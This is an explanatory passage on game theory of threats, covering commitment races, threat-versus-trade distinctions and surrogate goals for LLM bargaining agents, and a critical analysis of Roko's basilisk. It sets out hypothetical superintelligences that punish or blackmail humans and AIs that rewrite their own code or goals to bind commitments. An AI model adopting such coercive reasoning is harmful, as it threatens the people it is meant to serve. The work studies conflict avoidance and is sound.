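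The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz's program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium.

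CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. A sturdier program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other that depends on the same kind of proof about itself. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without a proof.

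The theory allows many equilibria besides cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as is any pair of fixed actions that was stable in the ordinary game. More generally, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a family of results called folk theorems. According to these theorems, commitments of this kind can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

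In the threat game, the threatener can guarantee itself 0 by making no threats, and the target can limit its loss to 10 by paying. Suppose the two programs use a shared random number so that the target pays 30 per cent of the time, for an average payment of 3. If either program is paired with a different program, the target's always refuses to pay and the threatener's punishes every refusal. Neither party can gain by changing its program, so an average payment of 3 is an equilibrium. The same construction works for any amount between 0 and 10.

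Some equilibria include punishment. Suppose the programs coordinate so that the target pays 10 per cent of the time, refuses and is punished another 10 per cent of the time, and nothing happens otherwise. The threatener then averages 0.8 and the target −6, which is worse for both than an average payment of 3. Yet if the threatener changed its program, it would face constant refusal and get at most 0, and if the target changed its program, it would lose at least 10. The definition of equilibrium therefore allows such programs, though it is hard to imagine why anyone would write them. A folk theorem shows which outcomes could be stable but doesn't determine which one rational players would reach.

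One way to choose among equilibria is to let programs compete and see which become common. Duclaux and colleagues did this for the prisoner's dilemma, giving each program only partial information about its opponent. When the programs could learn more about each other, more cooperation could survive in equilibrium, and the competition produced more of it. The same may not hold for threats, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas a threatener does worse when its target escapes extortion.

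### Committing before thinking

Where several outcomes are stable, each side would like to fix its own program first and leave the other to adapt. Kokotajlo's (2019) post *The Commitment Races problem* describes the danger of this for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does, so each has a reason to commit as early as possible.

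Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent, whichever of them acts earlier. This gives an advantage because an agent that has learned of another's commitment will adapt to it. Adopting an updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once. But no real agent can work out all the consequences of its beliefs immediately, so it has to decide how long to think before committing. Thinking longer would lead to wiser commitments, but the agent might also discover what someone else has committed to.

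The threat game can illustrate the race. Each party either commits before examining the other or waits and examines the other first. The threatener commits to punishing, and the target commits to refusing. If only one commits before looking, the other adapts. If both wait, the threatener gets 5 on average and the target gets −5, assuming each is equally likely to be the one that then commits.

| | Target waits | Target commits to refusing |
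|---|---|---|
| Threatener waits | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener commits to punishing | 10, −10 | −2, −50 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, each wanting the other to swerve. Committing is best if the other side waits and worst if the other side has also committed. The threatener should commit if it thinks the chance that the target has committed is below 5/7, and the target should commit if it thinks the chance that the threatener has committed is below 1/9.

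Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has committed to refusing, and the target thinks there is a 5% chance that the threatener has committed to punishing refusal. Each then expects to do better by committing, so both do. The target ignores the threat and the threatener carries it out, so the target loses 50 and the threatener loses 2.

The threatener may carry out an ignored threat even when neither program is mistaken about the other. The race has an equilibrium in which the threatener commits one time in nine, the target commits five times in seven, and each knows the other's probability. Neither can do better by changing its own probability, yet the threatener carries out an ignored threat in about 8 per cent of their encounters.

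An agent can also enter a race for defensive reasons. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them, but that have slightly different ideas of bullying. For one, it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. For the other, it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got.

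These two standards can recommend very different divisions. Suppose the first agent can gain anything up to 10, and the second gains 10 minus half of whatever the first gets. The Nash solution gives them 10 and 5, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 6.7 each. If the first agent favours the Nash solution, it will ask for 10 in good faith. If the second favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it will treat that request as bullying, and in Kokotajlo's story the two agents end up at war.

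One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before they have worked out what a good commitment would be. They would gain as a group by learning more first, but each agent gains by committing sooner. He also thinks the danger may be greater for artificial agents than for people, because artificial agents can bind themselves by changing their code. He says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

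One side can sometimes defeat the other's commitment by refusing to look at it. A driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if the oncoming driver is wearing a blindfold. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither knows what the other has done, which is how the worst collisions happen.

### Telling a threat from a trade

Many defenders of FDT and UDT think a rational agent can avoid all this by accepting trades that benefit both sides and ignoring every threat. A target known to follow this policy would attract no threats and lose no worthwhile trades. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a reason to treat threats and trades differently: giving in to extortion encourages other people to try it, whereas a successful bargain doesn't encourage anyone to do harm.

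To follow the policy, an agent must be able to recognise a threat. In a LessWrong post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that a blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than some default, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. In a trade, the default is worse for you than the options on offer. The distinction therefore depends on the default. If the default were that your car gets blown up, for example, leaving it intact would count as a generous gift. But once somebody has made a demand, the default is no longer available, and you can't work out what it was from the payoffs of the remaining options.

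Nesov hypothesizes that people call a situation blackmail when they feel, through some intuitive process they don't understand, that they shouldn't cooperate. The word would then describe their feeling rather than a property of the situation. If so, anyone who tells an agent to ignore blackmail still has to work out when the agent should refuse to cooperate, which is most of the problem.

One commenter gave the example of a man who sees a child drowning and offers to pull her out for $1,000. This is a trade if the default is that he walks on, but extortion if the default is that he rescues her, as anyone should. When firefighters strike, the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering the public because they assume different defaults. Philosophers who write about coercion have a similar dispute over baselines.

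Another participant proposed distinguishing threats from offers by asking what the other party would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives. An ordinary passer-by would save the child anyway, so his demand for money is a threat, while someone indifferent to children would walk on, so his is an offer. But this test would give threateners a reason to make themselves indifferent or cruel, so that their threats would pass as offers. Nesov also objected that "an agent that can't respond to incentives" doesn't describe any particular agent. Such an agent might hand over $1,000 by default.

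Another suggestion was to consider whom your policy attracts, because you want traders to choose you and threateners to choose somebody else. This fits the reasoning behind a policy of refusal better than Nesov's definition does, but you still have to judge whether you would have been better off if the other party had left you alone.

Looking at what the speaker stands to lose might also help identify threats. In the discussion of Mikhail Samin's post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one participant noted that a statement isn't a threat if carrying it out leaves the speaker no worse off than never having made it. An example is a bank telling a homeowner that it will repossess the house if the mortgage payments stop. A homeowner who ignored every such warning would soon lose the house. This is close to Schelling's distinction between a threat and a warning.

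However, a threatener can change its own payoffs. If it has always enjoyed revenge, its announcement is a warning that the target should take seriously. If it acquired the taste in order to frighten people, the proposed policy requires the target to ignore the announcement, even though the threatener's present payoffs are the same. Another participant argued that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards him, so a threatener has an incentive to make itself look like a boulder. Samin answered that one shouldn't swerve for boulders that somebody sent to make people swerve, but the driver can follow that rule only if he knows where the boulder came from.

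### Why a threatener might not give up

Even if rational agents agreed on what counts as a threat, they might not all converge on ignoring threats. The argument for ignoring them is that a target does better with a policy that doesn't depend on the threatener's, because the threatener then has to adapt. Another critic of Samin's post pointed out that threateners have the same incentive to punish every refusal regardless of the target's policy, because the target then has to adapt. For agents to converge on ignoring threats, something would have to break this symmetry.

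The critic thought that cooperation among targets might favour them, as it would for the 100 targets facing one threatener. But other differences could favour threateners. In the threat game, the target loses 25 times as much in a clash as the threatener does, so it had to be much more confident before it committed in the race.

No accepted proof shows that all rational agents would ignore threats. When someone asked whether anyone could state the theory precisely enough to derive the outcomes Samin predicted, one participant recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem, though that is only second-hand evidence. Without a proof, the outcome in which targets would refuse and nobody threatens them remains one of several stable outcomes. A threatener that expects targets to give in can still be choosing its best policy, even if the next target refuses.

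Yudkowsky has proposed a less rigid policy, which Samin's post applies to threats in general. Suppose two people are dividing $10 in an ultimatum game and the responder thinks an equal split is fair. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer averages a little under $5. If he demands $9, the probability is slightly below 5/9. Unfair demands always earn the proposer less on average than an equal split would, but the responder still gets something from most of them.

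In the threat game, the target could pay a punisher slightly less than one time in six. The threatener would collect 10 when paid and lose 2 otherwise, for an average just below zero. This doesn't help the target much, because a threatener that has already committed will still punish it more than five times in six. The policy works better against threats that are expensive to carry out. If punishing cost the threatener 90, the target could pay almost nine times in ten without making the threat profitable.

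The policy also depends on knowing what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the target knows nothing about this, the post recommends refusing. Two players with different ideas of fairness will sometimes both end up with nothing, and a player who revises his idea of fairness after each rejection gives others a reason to be stubborn. If the proposer can make repeated offers, one who demands $9, succeeds half the time and otherwise falls back on an equal split averages $7. The responder can prevent this by refusing any second offer, but he then loses deals that the other side reopened for good reasons.

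### Making failed threats less harmful

Other research is about reducing the damage when agents fail to agree. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give each of them $5. Which is better for them depends on how they would play, and that may be unknown. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing the game so that everyone does at least as well as in the original game, however they would have played it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

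Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate it with a version of Chicken in which one player can also concede entirely, which gives him 0 and the other player 8. He would never do this, because swerving is always better for him. Before playing, the two agree to treat "dare" and "swerve" only as tokens, and bind themselves to act on the result in a prearranged way.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
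|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. If both players choose "dare", a lottery sends them into a real collision five times in twelve and otherwise makes both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. If only the first player dares, the second concedes entirely, and the first gives the second 3 of his own 8. The comparisons that matter to the players are unchanged, so they have no reason to play differently. They can accept the agreement even if each expects the other to swerve.

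The argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) had stated this assumption explicitly. It is plausible for calculating players, but a player who cared about a collision for reasons the payoffs left out might dare more readily.

The best-known version for threats is a surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann the following year. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.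 Bob makes the AI agent that bargains for him care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob suffers no harm.

In the threat game, the target's agent would treat the threatener burning 2 as if it were a punishment of 50. If the agent pays, the outcome is the same as before. If it refuses, the threatener still loses 2, but the target loses 0 instead of 50.

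Agreeing in advance to cancel every punishment wouldn't work, because the threat would be a bluff. The target would always refuse, so the threatener would have no reason to accept the agreement. An agent with a surrogate goal still has something to fear, even though its owner doesn't. Unlike a commitment to ignore all threats, a surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged, and nobody has to decide who would have won.

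*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. When the original programs would clash, both switch to an outcome that is better for everyone. In the threat game, they might replace the punishment with an outcome in which the target burns 10, leaving the threatener with 0 and the target with −10. A target that would otherwise have paid would then gain nothing by refusing. If the renegotiated outcome were any better for the target, refusing would be the better choice.

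A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about burnt money. She may also suspect that Bob, now safe from harm, has told it to refuse more often. Or she might keep threatening the advertisements, since both threats work equally well on the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could leave Bob worse off if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal or ignores it.

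Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which a model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The trained model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and the models could only give in or refuse. The experiments measured whether an agent responded to both threats the same way, but didn't test whether a threatener would trust such an agent enough to switch to the harmless threat.

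## Roko's basilisk

Two programs can influence each other's choices when each can read the other's code. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that people alive today and an artificial agent that nobody has built yet might influence each other in a similar way.

He had in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with benevolent aims. Yudkowsky had proposed that such an agent should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko wondered whether an agent with this goal might punish people who had known about existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity, but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. His reasoning has six steps:

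1. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent a great deal of suffering and death, so by its own standards it would be better if people had built it sooner.
2. Some people today can foresee how such an agent would treat those who knew about it and didn't help.
3. People who foresee punishment for not helping will help more.
4. A policy of punishing those who knew and didn't help would therefore bring the agent into existence sooner, and this gain would outweigh the harm done by the punishments.
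5. The agent will follow whichever policy is best overall, even when carrying it out no longer changes anything.
6. So the agent will punish people who knew about it and didn't help.

For the fifth step, Roko assumed that the agent would be an acausal decision-maker, one that considers links between choices other than cause and effect. He relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to FDT.

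The stakes in the first step could be very large. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptical website RationalWiki, mentions that more than 150,000 people die every day. If the agent could prevent all those deaths, over 6,000 people would die for each hour of delay. A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome regardless of who is harmed, might accept torturing some people to avoid that delay. Roko called such punishment unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

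Only people who have thought about the agent are at risk, because a threat can't influence anyone who has never heard of it. Reading the argument would therefore seem to endanger the reader, and LessWrong users later named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Roko offered the argument as an objection to building this kind of agent. When a commenter pointed out that threats of torture would make people storm the institute building the agent instead of donating to it, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the agent to have a different goal, one that wouldn't let it threaten people trying to reduce existential risk. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, explains how other websites mistook his objection for an argument in favor of building the agent. Roko claimed that if people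 built the agent, it would punish those who hadn't helped. Someone who accepts that claim can conclude that people should help, but can equally conclude, as Roko did, that nobody should build it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015. He later explained that he hadn't thought Roko was right but had feared that some unknown variant might work. He also said he was indignant that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself believed was dangerous. Other users promptly rejected Roko's argument, but journalists and other websites took the ban as a sign that LessWrong accepted it. One commenter on the later post made the fair point that many users had found some version plausible, even though almost nobody accepted Roko's own.

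### What the agent could gain by punishing

Suppose someone builds the agent, and it learns of a person who read Roko's argument years earlier and gave nothing. Punishing this person would take some of the agent's resources, and nobody would have built the agent any sooner as a result.

If the agent follows CDT, it won't punish people to influence what they did before it existed, because its choice can't affect the past. It might punish them to frighten people who are alive at the time, but this would be ordinary reputation-building, like the chain store's early price wars. A superintelligence would presumably have more direct ways to make people take it seriously.

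An EDT agent favors actions that are evidence of good outcomes, but carrying out the threat isn't evidence of any. The threat could only have affected whether and when people built the agent, and the agent already knows both. Even if it had no records of who had helped, punishing someone now wouldn't be evidence that people built it any sooner.

A policy-level theory could give the agent a reason to punish, because the agent would compare policies as they looked before it observed anything, including its own existence. It would have to consider which policy would have made its early creation most likely, even though it already knows when people created it.

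Besides setting aside what it knows, the agent must count logical links, as FDT does, and treat the expectations of people in 2010 as depending on the decision it makes later. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, an agent that counted only physical effects had no reason to rewrite itself, because the blackmailer was relying on an old copy of its code. People in 2010 made up their minds before the agent had any code, so its decision can't physically affect what they expected either.

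This amounts to Newcomb's problem with people as the predictor and the superintelligence as the chooser. Being created early corresponds to getting the million dollars, and punishing people corresponds to giving up the thousand. FDT recommends giving up the thousand only if the predictor is accurate enough, so the fifth step of Roko's argument requires accurate predictors as well as the right decision theory.

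It is also unclear why a superintelligence would reason this way about people who lived before it. If it started out following CDT, it might rewrite itself to keep commitments, but only ones that could influence people who had yet to choose. The LessWrong user Tailcalled raised this objection. Another user's *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the most sustained attempt to defend a version of the scenario, accepts the objection for an agent that considers only causal effects in a single universe. But it argues that an agent might instead want to exist in as large a share of all possible worlds as it can, and could then see a punishing policy as a way to increase that share.

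An agent that thought like this might look for policies that would have made it more likely to exist. But the reply assumes that the agent already has this unusual aim and considers logical links to the past when it chooses. A designer could build such an agent, or an agent might arrive at FDT by itself, but Tailcalled objected that there is no reason to expect this by default. If Schwarz is right that FDT is mistaken, a perfectly rational agent wouldn't reason this way.

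### Fear that doesn't depend on the agent

Even an agent that judges whole policies will punish only if punishing is the better policy. Let *B* be the value to the agent of one more person's help, and *C* the cost of punishing one person who didn't help. By the same inequality as in the threat game, punishment pays only if

*B*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *C*(1 − *p*₁),

where *p*₁ is the share of informed people who help if the agent really would punish, and *p*₀ is the share who help if it wouldn't.

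People today can't check what the agent would do, because nobody has written its code and it has no track record. Roko's argument may frighten them, but it would frighten them just as much if the agent were going to punish no one. The same share of people would therefore comply whether or not the agent punishes, so actually punishing people would use resources and gain it nothing.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how much depends on this. It assumes that 1,000 people know the argument, that each helper adds 1,000 to the agent's payoff, and that punishing a person subtracts only 1.

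| Helpers if the agent would punish | Helpers if it wouldn't | Return from punishing | Return from not punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 49,050 | 50,000 |
| 51 | 50 | 50,051 | 50,000 |
| 40 | 50 | 39,040 | 50,000 |

In the first row, fifty frightened people help regardless of the agent's real policy. The agent has already benefited from their fear, so it would waste 950 by punishing the others.

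The objection that punishment uses up resources isn't enough to rule it out in the second row. A superintelligence might have so many resources that punishing someone would use almost none of them. One extra helper in a thousand would then justify punishing everyone else, provided that this person helped only because the agent really would punish. The defender adds that the agent could use fewer resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible universes. But in the first row, punishment brings in no extra help, so it isn't worthwhile however few resources it uses.

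In the third row, ten people who would otherwise have helped the agent refuse because they can tell it is a torturer. Roko reacted this way to the agent he imagined. Better knowledge of the agent's policy could therefore make punishment less useful to the agent rather than more.

### What each side would have to know

Yudkowsky made much the same point in his first response to Roko, in 2010. He told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only doing so could give them a motive to follow through. If nobody can model the agent closely, its actual policy can't influence anyone. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to attempt such detailed thought would know enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough either.

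He gave a fuller explanation in a Reddit discussion in 2014. The most obvious objection to the basilisk, he wrote, is that the agent has no incentive to carry out its threat, since doing so uses resources and gains it nothing. He noted that this can be made precise with CDT, but he didn't think CDT settled the matter. Many theorists reject its advice to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and their reasons also challenge this first objection.

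Yudkowsky's second objection doesn't depend on CDT. Under a theory like his, two agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if each knows a great deal about the other, because each would prefer to defect while the other cooperates in the false belief that both will. Likewise, the basilisk would most like people to help because they believe in the punishment, and then not to punish anyone. A person would have to know the agent very well to rule this out. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get into this position even on purpose, and he saw no reason why anyone would want to.

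The agent also has to know that people's conduct depended on its real policy, since otherwise it has no reason to adopt a policy of punishment. To punish the right people, it must find out who understood the argument and didn't help. Programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other's code meet these requirements because each can inspect the other, but the basilisk's supposed targets have no code to inspect.

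The defender replies that people need to understand only the part of a superintelligence's reasoning that leads to punishment, and that this part is simple enough for a human to follow. Similarly, a weak chess player can predict that a champion will take an undefended queen.

A simple model can support a prediction only if nothing it leaves out would change the result. A person who follows Roko's six steps might also follow the objection that the agent could frighten people without punishing anyone. A superintelligence would surely notice this too, and would probably notice other considerations that no human has thought of. Two agents could both go through Roko's reasoning, and one could then decide to punish people while the other decides not to. Someone in 2010 who knew only the shared reasoning couldn't tell which agent people would build.

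The defender discusses a similar case, in which the agent thinks through the argument in an isolated part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion. The defender concedes that, under FDT, if an agent could rationally do this, the human was wrong to find the argument sound. The defender thinks the agent may be unable to consider even this simple idea without some logical link to the human's thought. But a shared thought isn't enough, because a person's expectation must depend on what the agent finally does.

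The defender also observes that either answer to whether the agent would punish might confirm itself. If people could tell that the agent would punish, their fear might make that policy worthwhile. If they could tell that it wouldn't, nobody would be afraid and the agent would have no reason to adopt the policy. The defender thinks the fear some people actually feel suggests that the agent would punish. But people who can't tell which policy the agent has would feel the same fear either way, so their fear is not evidence for either answer.

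Yudkowsky wrote that there were further obstacles he wouldn't describe, in case somebody found a way around them. The defender suspects he may just have wanted to reassure people. An argument nobody else has seen can't add much support to either side, but the problem of knowledge doesn't depend on it.

### Refusing, and being moved anyway

Yudkowsky also thinks that rational people would ignore such a threat. In his 2010 comment, he described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had proved this formally. An acausal trade is an exchange between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on its model of the other.

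FDT could give the superintelligence a reason to punish, but it also gives the target a way to reach this conclusion. Someone who reasoned about the basilisk as an FDT agent reasons about a blackmail letter would not let the prospect of punishment change what she does. A superintelligence that could predict this would gain nothing by including her in its policy of punishment.

A person's resolve to refuse might not protect her if enough other people give in. Refusal by everyone was only one of the stable outcomes when both sides could choose policies, and a threatener that can't tell who gives in from who refuses may punish the refusers for the sake of what it gets from the others.

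The defender adds that some people hear about precommitment only after they have thought about the agent in detail, and they can't be sure that a resolution made then will count. Timing makes no difference for an ideal UDT agent, because it follows the policy that would have been best all along. An anxious reader isn't such an agent, however, and may reasonably doubt that she could keep the resolution. The defender is right that precommitment doesn't settle the question, but a person needs it only against an agent that would really punish her, since she can ignore a bluff without it.

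The defender also argues that some people will be moved by the threat whatever philosophers say. Many people remain deeply disturbed by the idea even though they know the counterarguments and don't want the agent to exist, and some of them seem likely to act on their fear. The defender doubts that anyone can escape it by claiming to be different from everyone else who has followed the same simple argument.

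RationalWiki reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers on whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said it hadn't, 142 (8.8 per cent) said it had, and 189 (11.8 per cent) said it had but put this down to being worriers in general.

The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the whole community, and people who felt anxious didn't necessarily give money. The fear was real for some people, but it doesn't make punishment worthwhile. People who are moved by the idea alone would be moved just as much if the agent never punished anyone, so they raise *p*₁ and *p*₀ in the inequality by the same amount.

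Finally, the defender argues that even if there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent exists and would punish, the torture might be so terrible that someone who has already thought deeply about it would do better to help. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so great that the victim's expected loss is large even though the threat is very unlikely to be genuine. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI hands over some resources. A one in a trillion chance that the threat is genuine could be enough to make the AI comply, so it might want to change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

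The defender thinks the basilisk is different because it would be a product of human technology on this planet, perhaps within decades, not a being with power over the whole universe. That makes a superintelligence more likely than the mugger's story, but it doesn't mean the superintelligence is equally likely to torture someone for failing to help, or that helping is equally likely to prevent the torture. The 0.1 per cent figure isn't based on anything known about such agents. Someone who obeyed every threat with a large enough imagined penalty also couldn't limit what other people demanded.

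### Whether a benevolent agent would do it

A more direct objection to Roko's original version is that an agent with humanity's interests at heart wouldn't torture people for keeping their money. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would do so at about zero. He added that if he had expected a design to behave this way, he would have built a different one.

A benevolent agent has to count the victim's suffering as a loss of its own, whereas the threatener in the threat game considered the target's loss only because it affected the target's willingness to pay. Suppose that in the earlier example the agent thinks one victim's suffering is as bad as one helper's contribution is good, so that *B* and *C* are equal. If 50 of the 1,000 people would help anyway, punishment is worthwhile only if more than 525 would help an agent that really would punish.

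Roko could answer that one helper might save far more than one person from harm, since so many people die every day. The objection then depends on whether the agent would add up harms and benefits in this way. In the discussion of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one participant thought that Roko's moral argument needed only three steps: utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good, an agent following CEV would be a utilitarian, and so that agent would be dangerous. On this view, the argument didn't need threats from the future, because any example of a utilitarian atrocity would have worked as well. Yudkowsky rejected the second step because torture and blackmail conflict with what most people value.

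This is a strong reason to doubt that a well-designed benevolent agent would punish anyone, but it isn't a proof, because nobody has worked out exactly what CEV would recommend. It also doesn't apply to an agent that isn't benevolent, so the defender replaces Roko's benevolent agent with one that wants to promote some goal of its own and can do so only if it exists. Such an agent needn't care about its victims, so punishing them could require it to give up very little that it values.

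### Rival agents

Dropping the assumption that the agent is benevolent makes another objection more serious. If the agent could have almost any goal, people can imagine many such agents, some with opposing goals. One might torture people who didn't help to build it, while a rival might torture those who helped to build the first. Someone who gives in to the first agent therefore risks being tortured by the second.

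Pascal's wager holds that it is rational to live as though God exists because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is finite. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to this argument, which is that another god might punish people who worshipped for that reason. Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and in 2020 Roko compared his own argument to Pascal's wager and accepted that the same objection defeats it.

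One commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagined the agents competing for support. If one only threatened people, a competitor could attract more helpers by also promising a reward. Another could offer the same reward for a contribution of one cent. Since most people would prefer a world without torture, an agent that used only rewards might eventually win. Someone else replied that agents could promise anything because they wouldn't have to keep their promises, so a deceiver might win. If people can't tell whether the agents would keep their promises, the same doubt applies to their threats.

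The incentives created by rival agents may not cancel exactly. A person might have reason to think one kind of agent more likely than another, just as they might have better evidence for one god than for the rest. The defender also argues that agents that can compete across time could learn to cooperate, perhaps by agreeing on which threats to make. That is possible, but it requires still more knowledge on both sides, and people would have to foresee which agreement the agents would reach.

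The defender also considers whether superintelligences would protect weaker beings by converging on a norm against deliberately harming others, since every agent would benefit if most followed it. An agent that tortured people might then face retaliation from others. If it could lose even a millionth of the space it would otherwise control, torture would be worthwhile only if it raised the agent's chance of existing by a comparable amount. The defender isn't reassured, because the norm might protect only beings clever enough to take part in the bargaining. Humans kill and eat animals that can't argue with them, and a superintelligence might treat humans the same way. Nobody knows whether such norms would exist or whom they would cover, so they give little reason for either confidence or fear.

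Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the basilisk and similar thought experiments as a form of implicit religion, meaning beliefs outside recognised religions that resemble religious ones. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) draws on her work when it introduces LessWrong as a place where such ideas emerged. This research examines why people find the story compelling and how it spreads. Academic decision theory is more useful for judging the argument, though it mostly addresses the argument indirectly, through cases such as retro blackmail and Newcomb's problem.

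### When the scenario would make sense

The agent might also be unable to reach the people it wanted to punish, because they might have died. It would then have to create copies of them and punish the copies. RationalWiki points out that the information needed to reconstruct a particular person may no longer exist, and that the threat wouldn't influence someone who didn't regard a copy as himself. The defender suggests that the agent could simulate many roughly similar minds instead, but a person has even less reason to identify with those. The agent wouldn't have this problem if it arrived while its targets were still alive.

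Most people also have little influence over when anyone builds a superintelligence. The novelist Charles Stross observed that if such an agent arose through repeated improvements to a simpler program, humans would have only a very indirect role in creating its final form. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

For the scenario to be coherent, all the following conditions would have to hold together.

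| Condition | Present status |
|---|---|
| Someone will build a superintelligence that would prefer to have existed sooner | Uncertain, but possible |
| The target's help would noticeably affect whether or when this happens | Doubtful for most people |
| The agent judges policies without taking its own existence as given, and counts logical links to people's earlier choices | Doubtful |
| People help more because the agent really would punish, and would help less if it were bluffing | Known to fail |
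| The agent can know that its real policy had this influence | Known to fail, because there is no such influence |
| The extra help is worth more than the punishments cost | Known to fail, because there is no extra help |
| Enough targets would give in instead of refusing or trying to prevent the agent's creation | Doubtful |
| Rival agents don't cancel the incentive to help | Doubtful |
| The agent can harm the target, or a copy that the target cares about in the same way | Doubtful |

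Three of the conditions fail because people can't find out what an unbuilt agent would do. Any one of these failures removes the agent's reason to punish, so the scenario doesn't work today even if every doubtful condition holds.

People might not always be so ignorant of what the agent would do. Suppose an engineer has the finished code of a superintelligence and can prove that it will punish her if she delays switching it on. She is certain that if she does nothing, somebody else will eventually run the same code unchanged. Her decision to hurry could then depend on what the agent would actually do, so a policy of punishing delay might bring its creation forward. But if she could edit the code, she would do better to remove the punishment than to hurry.
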